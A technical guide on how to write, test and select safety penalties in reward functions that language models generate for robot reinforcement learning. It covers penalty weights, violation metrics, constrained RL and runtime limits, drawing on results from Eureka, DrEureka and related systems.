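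If penalties make the total reward per step negative and a fall ends the episode, the robot may learn to fall early, which is worse than learning to stand still. At −0.05 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps gives a total reward of −50, while falling after 20 steps gives −1.

Terms that have nothing to do with safety can cause the same problem. In a Eureka run that Yang and colleagues repeated with a newer model, the reward for the running humanoid had one term for speed and another, with a maximum of 1, for matching the average speed of all the simulated robots. Over three iterations, the model cut the weight on speed from 1 to 0.2 and then 0.1, with the comment "for better scaling". The task score, which is 1 for the human-written reward, fell from 2.27 to 0.41 and then 0.03. A likely explanation is that the robots could get the full reward from the second term by all standing still, since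 they would then match the average speed.

A task score near zero together with penalties near zero is a good sign that a penalty is too strong. Eureka's standard advice in that case is to rewrite the entire reward function, which could discard a safety term that only needed a smaller weight. Reducing the weight tenfold and training again is a simpler first step. Another option is to introduce the penalty gradually, after the robot has learned to move.

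### Automatic weight tuning

Language models seem to be better at proposing reward terms than at choosing the numbers for them. Yang and colleagues found that Eureka's search made performance worse in 23% of cases on one benchmark. In 75% of those cases, the model had changed only the weights. In some searches, it kept switching between the same few values.

Their own system separates the two jobs. A language model proposes 16 reward functions, and a filter removes near-duplicates. Bayesian optimisation then tunes the weights in each remaining function. It fits a statistical model that predicts the task result from the weights tried so far, picks the weights with the largest expected improvement, trains a policy with them and updates the statistical model. After up to ten rounds, the results go back to the language model, which revises the terms.

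| Benchmark | Measure | Eureka | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | score relative to human-written reward | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Two-handed tasks | success rate | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| ManiSkill2 | success rate | 44.9% | 79.2% |

These are large gains for the same number of training runs, although the paper's text reports a 132% improvement on Isaac Gym and the scores in its table give 113%. When the researchers let the language model choose the numbers instead, the results were worse on the tasks they compared.

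The tuning target is the success rate or the benchmark's task score, and it doesn't include safety. If a torque penalty slows the robot down, this kind of tuning will tend to shrink its weight. The penalty can remain if it also helps with the task. In one experiment, removing a penalty on an object's turning speed lowered a robot hand's task score, so tuning for that score favored keeping the penalty. Tuning doesn't favor a penalty that only prolongs the life of a motor, because the penalty doesn't raise the score.

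Yang and colleagues' published examples show two more practical problems. In one reward for the robot hand, tuning changed two named parameters from 1.0 to 1.1134, but the function uses only one of them. The relative score rose from 0.93 to 1.17, which is a lot for an 11% change in one parameter, so some of the gain may be variation between training runs. In the next version of the reward, tuning again changed the named parameters, but not the weights 0.7 and 0.3, which were written directly into the sum. Tuning could also miss a penalty weight written that way, such as the 10 in the humanoid's fall penalty.

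Other systems tune weights by comparing examples of behaviour. In *R*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) have language models write several "critic" functions, each of which picks the better of two stretches of robot movement. The system combines the critics' votes, keeps the high-confidence comparisons, and adjusts the reward's parameters so that the preferred movement receives a higher reward. Li and colleagues report better results than strong baselines and human-designed rewards on a range of robot control tasks.

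Each comparison limits the penalty weight from one side. An arm that earns 70 for progress without violations ties with one that earns 80 with ten violations when the weight is 1. If the critics prefer the first arm, the tuning has to raise the weight above 1. If they look only at progress, they prefer the second, and the tuning lowers the weight below 1. Safety therefore affects the weights only if the critics measure it, and a language model that left joint limits out of the reward could leave them out of the critics too.

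*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) similarly updates the reward's parameters wherever the reward and the language model rank behaviours differently, which improved training on tasks such as picking up a cube. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (2026) instead fits the weights to human preferences, so hazards people can't see are unlikely to affect the weights.

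*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also criticises reward generation for relying on coarse signals such as success rates. For a safety term, the simplest remedy is to have the tuning find the highest task score among weights that keep violations below a set limit. Some training methods adjust the weight during training for the same purpose. Without such a limit, it is safer to exclude the safety weights from automatic tuning and set them by the break-even rule.

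### Four tests to run on the code

The mechanical test for missing terms extends easily to a penalty's direction, shape and size:

1. Feed in a state that breaks the limit and check that the total reward changes.
2. Check that it goes down.
3. Double the violation and check that the reward goes down further.
4. Compare the drop with the most the task terms can pay in one step.

The function below does all four. It takes three states that are identical except that one is safe, one is over the limit, and one is twice as far over it.

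```python
def test_penalty(reward, safe, over, twice_over, task_max):
    r0, r1, r2 = reward(safe), reward(over), reward(twice_over)
    assert r1 != r0, "the violation has no effect"
    assert r1 < r0, "the violation raises the reward"
    assert r2 < r1, "a larger violation costs no more"
    return (r0 - r1) / task_max
```

Working through the published rewards by hand gives these results:

| Reward | Does a violation lower the total? | Does doubling it lower the total further? | Size of the drop |
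|---|---|---|---|
| Go1, human-written: joint limit | yes | yes | 0.02 for 0.1 radians, equal to the maximum speed reward |
| Go1, GPT-4: joint limit | yes | no, it stays at zero | the whole step's reward |
| Eureka: spinning object | yes | no, the penalty falls from 0.12 to 0.07 | at most a quarter of the task reward |
| Humanoid: low torso | yes | no, a lower torso costs the same | 7% of the task reward at 5 m/s |
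| Cube: turning faster than 0.25 rad/s | no, the reward rises from 0.25 to 0.47 at 0.5 rad/s | no, it rises again | no penalty |

Failing the doubling test isn't always a fault, since a penalty of fixed size can be reasonable where no violation is acceptable.

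## Measuring violations and using them to select a reward

A Eureka-style search keeps only the candidate with the highest task score, so a reward function can pass every test on its code and still never be used on the robot.

### How ranking by task score discards safety terms

Ma and colleagues describe this problem in DrEureka. They argue that a robot can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search for the highest score favours reward functions without terms such as a torque penalty. They did not count how many candidates with torque penalties Eureka had rejected.

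A simple calculation suggests the effect could be strong. Suppose the language model includes a torque penalty in 8 of 16 candidates, and the scores also vary for unrelated reasons. If the penalty doesn't affect the score, the highest-scoring candidate contains it half the time. If the penalty lowers the score by one standard deviation of the unrelated variation, the highest-scoring candidate contains it only about 12% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. Eureka then shows the language model only that candidate, so if it lacks the penalty, the model has to come up with the penalty again.

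The two Go1 rewards from DrEureka, one written with a safety instruction and one without, show how the choice would go. The task score for each time step is $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$, where $v$ is the forward speed, and the search adds it up over the episode. In simulation, the policy trained without the instruction averaged 1.83 metres per second and the other averaged 1.70. Treating both speeds as constant gives

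$$e^{-(1.83-2)^2/0.25} \approx 0.89 \qquad e^{-(1.70-2)^2/0.25} \approx 0.70$$

The reward whose policy fell on its face at the starting line in the real world scores 0.19 higher per step. Eureka never made this comparison because the two rewards came from separate searches with different prompts. But if GPT-4 had written both in the same search, Eureka would probably have kept the wrong one.

Assuming a constant speed is a significant simplification. If the faster robot's speed alternated evenly between 1.53 and 2.13 metres per second, its average score would be 0.67, slightly below that of a robot moving at a steady 1.70. The published averages don't show how much either robot's speed varied.

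The safety instruction changes what GPT-4 writes, but DrEureka's search still ranks candidates by task score alone. How much this matters depends on the score. For the hand that turns a cube, the score stops rising at 0.25 radians per second, so a reward that makes the hand spin the cube violently has no advantage over one that turns it at that speed. For the robot on the yoga ball, the score is 1 for every time step, regardless of torque. Capping the score is a simple way to protect against over-exertion when an engineer can specify a sufficient speed.

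### Charging for violations

The simplest correction is to subtract a charge for violations from the task score before ranking:

$$S' = S - \kappa V$$

Here $S$ is the average task score per step, $V$ is the share of steps in violation, and $\kappa$ is the size of the charge. The break-even rule for penalty weights applies here too, except that it now decides which reward the search keeps. To reverse the choice between the two Go1 rewards, $\kappa$ has to exceed 0.19 divided by the difference in violation rates. The rates in this table are invented:

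| Violation rate, faster gait | Violation rate, slower gait | Smallest charge that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0% | 3.9 |

The choice of which violations to penalize matters as much as the size of the penalty. The faster gait dragged the robot's hip along the ground. If the hip was touching the ground nearly all the time and the search counted that as a violation, a penalty of about 0.2 would have been enough to change which reward was selected. Penalizing only joint-limit violations might not have changed the selection, because a robot can drag its hip with every joint in range.

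The last row shows the weakness of this method. When violations are rare, the charge has to be several times the highest possible task score, and a single hard blow per episode would need an even larger one. For such limits, it is simpler to reject every candidate that exceeds a permitted rate and rank the rest by task score:

```python
def choose(candidates, allowed):
    def worst_excess(c):
        return max(c.violation_rate[k] - allowed[k] for k in allowed)
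    passing = [c for c in candidates if worst_excess(c) <= 0]
    if passing:
        return max(passing, key=lambda c: c.task_score)
    return min(candidates, key=worst_excess)
```

The last line keeps the candidate that comes closest to meeting the limits in early iterations, when perhaps none stays within all of them. A policy that barely moves may well be selected at that stage, so an engineer might also want a minimum task score. The violation rates should go into the reward reflection as well, because otherwise it won't show the language model why a fast candidate was rejected.

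Another option is to count any violation as a failure. *ENPIRE* (2026), which has coding agents improve policies on real robots, confines the robot to a safe range of positions and movements. Leaving that range immediately fails the task and triggers a reset. The success rate then includes violations, so nobody has to choose a penalty size, but a tiny excess counts as much as a dangerous one.

### Violation rates on two simulated tasks

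A student course project reports some of the few published violation rates for policies trained on generated rewards. The two GPT-4o rewards for the simulated Fetch arm, one for pick-and-place and one for sliding, also come from this project. The students compared these single-attempt rewards with rewards from a Eureka-style search. They trained each policy for up to 500,000 interactions with the simulator, then tested it over 100 episodes.

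The project measured how often a command exceeded a set size (an action violation) and how often the change between consecutive commands exceeded a set size (a jerk violation).

| Task | Reward | Success | Action violations | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | single attempt | 37% | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Pick and place | Eureka-style search | 52% | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Slide | single attempt | 14% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
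| Slide | Eureka-style search | 64% | 11.9% | 14.3% |

The search improved success and reduced action violations on both tasks, although it didn't select for safety. This may be because an arm that has finished its task can hold still, while one that keeps failing keeps sending large commands. Jerk violations fell on pick-and-place but rose on sliding. Ranking by success may therefore reduce some violations, but an engineer can't rely on it to do so.

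The students then subtracted physical penalties from the generated reward. Each penalty had the form $\max(0, v - \tau)^2$, where $v$ is a measured quantity and $\tau$ its threshold. The penalties covered command size, jerk and task-specific hazards, such as object speed, drops and slamming the object on the table. A single coefficient, the penalty strength, multiplied all the penalties.

| Penalty strength | Success, pick and place | Success, slide |
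|---|---|---|
| Eureka-style reward, no added penalty | 52% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 3% | 62% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% |

At strength 1.0, the sliding policy kept almost all of its success, while action violations fell from 11.9% to 2.9% and jerk violations from 14.3% to 4.8%. But at the same strength, pick-and-place success dropped to 3%, and action violations rose to 59.2% even though the penalty covered command size. Jerk violations were only 0.1%, so the policy was apparently sending large commands that hardly changed, as it would if it pushed steadily in one direction.

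This may be partly because the penalty squares the excess, so small excesses are barely penalised. At strength 1.0, a command that exceeds its threshold by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.01, as much as being one centimetre further from the target does in the single-attempt reward. The violation rate still counts that command as a full violation. A policy could therefore exceed the threshold slightly most of the time and lose little reward.

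The students also watched videos of the failed policies and described them as too cautious but visually safe, despite a 59.2% action violation rate. This is another reason to measure violations instead of judging them by eye.

Given these results, a search based on success alone would keep the unpenalised reward on sliding, where it succeeded in 64% of episodes and the penalised reward in 62%. With 100 episodes each, the sampling error on that difference is about ±13 percentage points, so choosing it would mean losing a fourfold reduction in action violations for a gain that may not exist. Subtracting about 0.22 times the action violation rate from the success rate would reverse the choice.

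On pick-and-place, a search based on success would choose a policy the students trained with a small penalty for straying from a reference policy. It succeeded 93% of the time, the highest success rate on either task, but 57.5% of its command changes were jerk violations, more than twice the rate with the Eureka-style reward.

The evidence is weak. It comes from coursework on two simulated tasks, and the write-up gives neither the violation thresholds nor the variation between repeated training runs. That variation may be large, because success on sliding was 64% without the penalty, 47% at strength 0.1 and 62% at strength 1.0, and there is no obvious reason why the weaker penalty should do more harm. The students did not measure force, torque or collisions with people. They recorded object speed, drops and table slams, which are closer to physical damage than command size is, but left the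 results out for brevity. The report is dated 2025 in its footer and cites a preprint from July of that year.

### Reward searches that measure more than the task

In a larger test, *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rewards for a simulated robot that crosses a 12-metre square among up to 20 people. The search first checks each candidate against recorded paths, using rules that prioritise success, then progress, then collision avoidance. It later trains policies on the candidates, and a language model ranks them using several metrics at once.

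They compared the result with a hand-written reward, with Eureka and with CARD, another system that has a language model write and refine reward code. All four used the same policy network and training procedure. In the harder setting, people could change their goals on the way:

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Intrusion time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.35% | 7.88% | 4.18 |
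| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 7.71 |

EvoNav's reward led to the fewest collisions, and Eureka's led to more than the hand-written one. The last column shows the share of time the robot spends in places where people are about to be, which the simulator treats as a danger event. On this measure, all three automated methods did much worse than the hand-written reward. The gap between EvoNav and the hand-written reward was even wider in the easier setting (8.89 against 3.06).

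A likely reason is that a collision ends the episode before the robot reaches its goal, so even a search that selects only for success has to reduce collisions. Cutting across someone's path doesn't lower the success rate if nobody gets hit, and it may save time. The averages are better evidence than the one scene that Zhao and colleagues illustrate, which gives a different impression because the hand-written reward's policy intrudes on people and EvoNav's keeps its distance. The simulated people never react to the robot, whereas a real person might step aside or stop.

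Recent systems seem to have made less progress on joints, motors and contact. Sadikoglu and colleagues choose their final policy by comparing a video model's descriptions of how well each policy matches the request. They measured joint jerk and joint speed on a real Go2 only after the search had chosen the policy. Over seven or eight trials per policy, they found less jerk than with the manufacturer's controller. Their jerk figure is a root mean square, though, which can hide a single jolt in an otherwise smooth run.

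In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have a language model derive the task score itself from a description of the robot and its task. If the description omits a torque limit, the score may omit it too, as with the success criteria in Heng and colleagues' system.

Judging each goal separately might make it harder for speed to outweigh safety. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods ask a language model which of two movements is better overall, which hides competing objectives. Their method asks for a comparison on each objective, trains a model to score each one separately, and combines the scores into a single reward. In four simulated environments for four-legged robots, the resulting policies did about as well as or better than those trained on expert rewards. An engineer could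 add motor strain as an objective, but the language model would need torque readings to judge it, and the combined reward can still give motor strain too little weight.

None of these searches ranks rewards by how often the trained robot exceeds a joint, torque or force limit. Most simulators already compute the necessary readings, so the obstacle is more likely that benchmarks don't require them.

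### Dangerous motion from a sound reward

Even a well-chosen reward with working safety terms can produce a dangerous robot, because the policy also depends on the simulated physics it trained in. In DrEureka, GPT-4 writes the domain randomization settings as well as the reward. Ma and colleagues kept the same Go1 reward, which had a joint-limit factor and a smoothness factor, and changed only the guidance GPT-4 received on how widely to vary 13 physical properties.

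Normally, GPT-4 received a range for each property within which an existing policy still performed well. In one variation of the experiment, it received only the names of the properties. In another, it received very wide default ranges. For example, the tested range for gravity allowed changes of up to 1 metre per second squared in any direction, while the default range allowed 10, enough to cancel gravity altogether. GPT-4 wrote 16 settings in each case, and the researchers tested a policy for each on the real robot:

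| Guidance to GPT-4 | Average real speed | Average distance on a 5-metre track |
|---|---|---|
| Tested ranges | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| Names only | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Wide default ranges | 0.08 m/s | 0.28 m |

The bottom two rows show the experiments in which 15 of 16 policies moved dangerously and often triggered the Go1's power cut-off. Nobody could have predicted this by inspecting the reward code, because it was identical to the version that ran well.

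The researchers recorded these runs as 0 metres per second and 0 metres travelled. The averages imply that the one remaining policy in the names-only group covered almost the whole track at about 1.4 metres per second. Scoring the others as zero is reasonable for comparing speeds, but a safety record needs to distinguish a robot that thrashes from one that stands still, and these scores treat them the same.

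The poorly informed settings made training in simulation difficult, which was some warning. But each policy was trained and evaluated under its own simulated physics, so the scores were not comparable. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that they had no method for choosing which policies to deploy.

### A test protocol

A useful test starts with limits that the engineer sets before seeing any results, because it is tempting afterwards to relax a threshold that the fastest policy narrowly misses. These limits come from the list of safety requirements, and some require measurements on the robot. *Booster Lab* (2026), for example, takes a humanoid's limits from the measured torque and speed curves of its motors, which gives 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second for the knee. If the simulator caps torque at the limit, no reading can exceed it, so the test should count how often the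 joint reaches the limit.

The code that counts violations should be separate from the reward function and read the simulator's state directly. If the count relied on the reward's own penalties, it would miss violations whenever the language model had left out a penalty or miscounted it. Safety research already separates the two, as in the Safety Gymnasium tasks used in *SB-TRPO* (2025), which compute a cost apart from the reward for violations such as touching a hazard, moving it or exceeding a speed limit.

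A language model can write this checker too. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) includes a prompt for a function that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, based on a written description of what counts as unsafe. The prompt instructs the model to be "a little more conservative" and flag near-violations too. This instruction suits training a cautious policy but would inflate a violation rate, so a prompt for a measuring tool should omit it and state the exact limits. A person should write the description, so that the checker doesn't miss the same requirements as the reward.

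#### Rates, averages and peaks

A single violation rate can be misleading. Suppose two grippers each have a force limit of 15 newtons and run in 100-step episodes. One presses slightly too hard for 20 steps, while the other strikes the object once.

| Measure | Slight squeeze | Single blow |
|---|---|---|
| Excess force | 1 N for 20 steps | 60 N for 1 step |
| Steps over the limit | 20% | 1% |
| Episodes over the limit | 100% | 100% |
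| Average excess over all steps | 0.2 N | 0.6 N |
| Peak force | 16 N | 75 N |

The blow looks 20 times safer when measured by the share of steps, but the two are equal by the share of episodes. Only the peak shows which one is likely to break a glass. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both averages for each joint over 30 runs on a real arm and the maximum over all time steps. Peaks tend to grow with the length of a test, so a fair comparison uses the same number of episodes for each policy.

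The simulator also has to record force often enough to catch a peak. In the simple spring model of an impact, an arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms stays in contact with a person's hand for about 23 milliseconds. The LEAP hand's controller runs 20 times per second, or every 50 milliseconds, so force readings taken at that rate could miss such an impact. The simulator usually computes physics in much shorter steps, and the checker should keep the highest force from all of those steps.

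#### Violations during training

Violations during training matter most when the robot learns on hardware, because each one can cause damage. In that case, the engineer should report the number of violations and the worst one, along with the results for the finished policy. Violations in simulation do no harm, but their trend can help the engineer decide what to change. If violations were falling steadily when training stopped, longer training may help. If they rose along with the task score, the policy was probably learning to score higher by breaking the limit, and a stronger penalty or a different reward is the better remedy.

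#### Success beside violations

A robot that does nothing rarely violates a limit, so a violation rate means little without the success rate. In the student project, a pick-and-place policy trained on the lowest of three generated rewards at each step had no jerk violations, but it succeeded in 4% of episodes. The engineer can also report violations separately for successful episodes, which shows whether the robot can do the task within its limits.

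A policy's success at its task also doesn't show how much it strains the robot. In DrEureka's comparison of hip torques on the real Go1, the policies with the higher torques ran at an average of 1.43 metres per second, faster than the policies from the human-designed setup.

#### Enough tests under the same physics

Every candidate should be tested under the same set of simulated conditions, whatever domain randomization it trained with. The set should include the real robot's measured friction, mass and motor strength, and plausible variations on them. These conditions should not be used in training, because a policy may then fit only them.

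Detecting rare violations takes many episodes, just as detecting rare omissions takes many sampled rewards. About 3,000 episodes without a violation are needed to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes contain one, which is feasible in simulation. The calculation has to count episodes rather than time steps, because consecutive time steps are too similar to be independent tests.

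Some candidates have few violations by luck, and a search that selects for few violations will favour them. Cardenoso and Caarls found automated reward design to be so variable that the average candidate fails. The engineer should therefore retest the selected reward by training several new policies on it, with different random seeds, and reporting violations for all of them. The reward fails this test if only one policy in five has few violations.

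#### The first run on hardware

Simulated readings only predict what the real robot will do. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* assumed in simulation that each joint reached its commanded speed within one time step, and the breakdown of energy use changed substantially on the real arm. The first run should therefore be short and slow, with no people within reach and an independent power cut-off. A legged robot can start on a tether. In the yoga ball experiments, Ma and colleagues strapped the Go1 to a person at the centre of the test area and limited its speed outdoors.

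After each run, the engineer compares the logged peaks with the simulated ones before increasing the speed, load or length of the run. A torque peak well above anything in simulation is a reason to stop, even if it is within the limit, because it shows that the simulation is inaccurate in some way. Engineers usually run too few hardware tests to establish a low violation rate from those tests alone. For example, eight runs without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of 31%.

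## Enforcing limits outside the reward function

Some limits, such as the torque that would strip a gear, are not worth exceeding for any gain in task reward. An engineer can state these limits as constraints on training or build them into the controller that runs the robot.

### Limits that penalties failed to enforce

Two robot-learning experiments from before 2025 tested penalties directly, without language models writing the rewards.

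In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023) wanted a robot arm to learn manipulation tasks on real hardware, starting from ten demonstrations. They began with MoDem, an existing algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Although the researchers had already capped the arm's speed, acceleration and torque in software, it triggered a safety fault within its first two exploration episodes when it had to push a block up a slope.

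They then added a torque penalty in simulation and varied its weight over three orders of magnitude. They counted a violation when the robot exceeded the manufacturer's torque limits or pressed with more than 100 newtons. The penalty could reduce torque late in training, but a large spike remained at the start. With the penalty, the robot never learned the hardest of the four tasks, turning a bottle upright in the hand.

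A penalty can teach the robot only after a violation has happened. Early in training, MoDem's predictions were reliable only near the demonstrations, but its planner sampled from all possible actions. MoDem-V2 changes how the robot explores. It starts with actions close to the demonstrated ones, gradually hands control to the planner, and avoids actions whose value is uncertain. It generally committed far fewer violations in simulation, and learned all four tasks on the real arm from about two hours of data or less. This result matters mainly for robots that learn on hardware, because in a Eureka-style system the violations early in training happen in a simulator and do no damage.

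The other experiment found violations in fully trained policies. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move every joint as fast as possible within its limits. Their "hard" penalty set the reward for a time step to zero if a joint exceeded its position or speed limit, much like the joint-limit factor in GPT-4's reward for the Go1. Their "soft" penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed 50% of either limit. Their own method used no penalty and let the policy choose only among accelerations that respect the limits. They tested each policy over 1,000 episodes:

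| Method | Decisions per second | Episodes with a violation | Highest position | Highest speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard penalty | 240 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| Soft penalty | 240 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Safe accelerations only | 240 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Hard penalty | 20 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 | 0.58 |
| Soft penalty | 20 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.44 |
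| Safe accelerations only | 20 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A position or speed of 1.00 is exactly at the limit. The soft penalty prevented most violations but made the arm much slower, because it also penalised permitted speeds. The hard penalty led to more violations and a slower arm than the safe range did. The task is a severe test because it rewards working right at the limits. A better-tuned penalty might have done better, but it still couldn't guarantee that the arm would stay within its limits.

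### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and the violations separate. A cost function might return 1 for every time step in which a joint is out of range. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted cost per episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, describe a standard way to solve this. The policy trains on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and the algorithm regularly adjusts $\lambda$, the multiplier. In simplified form, the update is

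$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr)$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the average cost in recent episodes and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier is a penalty weight that rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Consider again the arm whose fast policy earns 80 with ten violations and whose slower policy earns 70 with none. Let $d = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and suppose that training finds the higher-scoring policy before each update:

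| Update | $\lambda$ before | Fast policy's score | Slow policy's score | Violations | Change in $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 70 | 10 | $0.1 \times (10 - 2) = +0.8$ | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 72 | 70 | 10 | $0.1 \times (10 - 2) = +0.8$ | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 64 | 70 | 0 | $0.1 \times (0 - 2) = -0.2$ | 1.4 |

If the updates continue, $\lambda$ falls until the fast policy scores higher again, then jumps back up. It oscillates around 1, the break-even weight for this arm, without anyone having to calculate that weight. The engineer only has to choose $d$, which has a physical meaning.

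#### A limit on the average

In this example, an arm that uses the fast policy in one episode out of five averages two violations per episode, exactly the maximum allowed. Its average reward is 72, compared with 70 for an arm that never violates its joint limit. Constrained training that works perfectly will therefore favor the first arm, even though it breaks its joint limit ten times in each fast episode. That may be acceptable for motor heating, where damage builds up slowly, but not for a glass that breaks at the first blow.

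Setting $d$ to zero removes this loophole in theory, because costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every episode's cost is zero. In practice, training only approximates the solution, and with $d = 0$ the multiplier can rise but never fall, which may make the robot overcautious. Another option is to assign a cost of 1 to any episode that contains a violation, so that $d$ becomes the permitted share of episodes with violations.

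Training can also fail to keep the average cost within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained a simulated car with the standard multiplier method and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In the heaviest traffic, 39.2% of test episodes exceeded 25 and 31.6% exceeded 100, so the average cost must have been above 31.6. In the lightest traffic, 14.0% of episodes exceeded 100, which is compatible with an average below 25.

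The researchers also tried to warn the car earlier by having CLIP, a model that matches images with text, score the camera view against descriptions of danger. The share of episodes above 100 fell to 19.4% in the heaviest traffic but rose to 32.7% in the lightest. A separate analysis on a simulated race track found no evidence that the scores changed before a collision.

### A task made entirely of limits

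In Constraints as Rewards, Ishihara and colleagues removed the reward and described their six-legged robot's task with limits alone, each with its own multiplier. The robot had to keep its body off the floor, keep its hip speeds below 2.0 radians per second, and end upright and level without falling. Breaking the speed limit ended the episode.

They added the limits in stages and measured the results over ten runs:

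| Limits used in training | Body contact with the floor | Highest hip speed, average over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final pose, falling | 0.5% | 3.0 rad/s |
| The same, plus body contact | 0.1% | 8.9 rad/s |
| The same, plus hip speed | 1.0% | 1.1 rad/s |
| The same, plus a level body | 0.6% | 1.7 rad/s |

When the constraints limited body contact but not hip speed (second row), the robot mostly kept its body off the floor but swung its legs at more than four times the speed that the researchers later permitted. Adding a speed limit fixed this. Body contact with the floor never quite reached zero, even in the versions that prohibited it, so constraining a behavior in training does not guarantee that the robot will avoid it.

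Using the policy trained with all the limits, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses tested. Ishihara and colleagues also tried five hand-designed rewards in simulation. None of them got the robot upright, though the researchers don't claim that no reward could. They note that their approach is less suited to tasks where no fixed limit defines success, such as walking as fast as possible, and suggest combining rewards with constraints. A language model could then write the reward for speed while a person controls the list of limits.

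The training algorithm also matters. The multiplier method that Tetteh and Fleming used for their car failed to learn this standing task, while two others succeeded.

### Language models that write the cost function

Constrained training needs code that computes the cost, and a language model can write it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses a language model this way in PROCO, a method for training policies only from recorded data. Such recordings may contain few or no violations because operators step in before anything goes wrong. PROCO's prompt explains the sensor readings and asks for a slightly conservative test based on a written description.

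PROCO checks the generated function against data. The function should flag all of 100 known unsafe samples and, to provide a margin, between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. In one task, a robot pushes a box among obstacles, and the written description defines being within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar as unsafe. OpenAI's o4-mini first set the distances at 0.30 metres for hazards and 0.45 for pillars, which flagged only 2% of the safe samples. After feedback, it widened them to 0.60 and 0.75, which flagged 40%. Its third version used 0.45 and 0.60.

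For a walking robot with a speed limit, the first function included a 5% margin but still missed two of the 100 unsafe samples. The observations contain only the speed at the end of each time step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step. Someone comparing the code with the description would probably not have noticed this.

PROCO then learns to predict how the robot moves, simulates short continuations of the recordings, and identifies states that lead to violations. The researchers added it to three existing methods and tested them on 17 simulated tasks:

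| Existing method | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward without | Average reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The gain in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is at most 10 per episode, so it can still break its limit regularly. The researchers had removed all the violations from the training data, which put the existing methods at a disadvantage because they learn from violations. With all the violations restored, adding PROCO to FISOR still improved safety but reduced the reward.

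PROCO removes the need to choose a penalty weight, but a person still supplied each requirement, and the list has to be complete. The description for the walking robot covers only speed, so a language model can follow it without limiting torque. The 100 unsafe samples would not show that a torque limit is missing either, because the benchmark used the same definition of unsafe to select them.

### Limits while the robot runs

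A constraint used only in training does not stop the finished policy from making a dangerous move. The simplest protection at run time is a clamp, which limits each command to a permitted range. If the clamp limits torque to 30 newton-metres, a command of 50 is reduced to 30. The clamp works regardless of the reward function, and a search that ranks reward functions by task score cannot discard it.

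A clamp limits the command but not all of its consequences. Suppose a joint is 0.3 radians from its end stop, is moving towards it at 2 radians per second, and can brake at no more than 5 radians per second squared. It needs $2^2/(2 \times 5) = 0.4$ radians to stop, so it will hit the end stop whatever the controller does next.

Kiemel and Kröger's safe range accounts for this braking distance. At each decision, it includes only accelerations that respect the limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and leave at least one permitted choice at every later decision. The policy outputs a number $m$ between −1 and 1, and the controller converts it into an acceleration:

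$$a = a_{min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{max} - a_{min})$$

If the safe range runs from −5 to 1, an output of 0 gives −2 and an output of 1 gives 1. Every possible output maps into the safe range, so even an untrained policy stays within the joint limits.

Limits on joint motion don't cover collisions. A torque clamp does little to reduce the force of a collision, because most of that force comes from the arm's momentum. In the spring model of an impact, an arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms that hits a person's hand at 1 metre per second produces a peak force of about 550 newtons, even with its motors off. Lancaster and colleagues also point out that very tight clamps may leave a robot too weak for its task, while loose ones let unsafe actions through.

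#### A tested way to stop

*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) extended the idea to collisions and torque. Ten times a second, the system simulates the movement the policy proposes, followed by braking to a stop. If the simulation shows no collision or excessive torque, the robot carries out the movement. Otherwise, it follows the braking path that passed the previous check.

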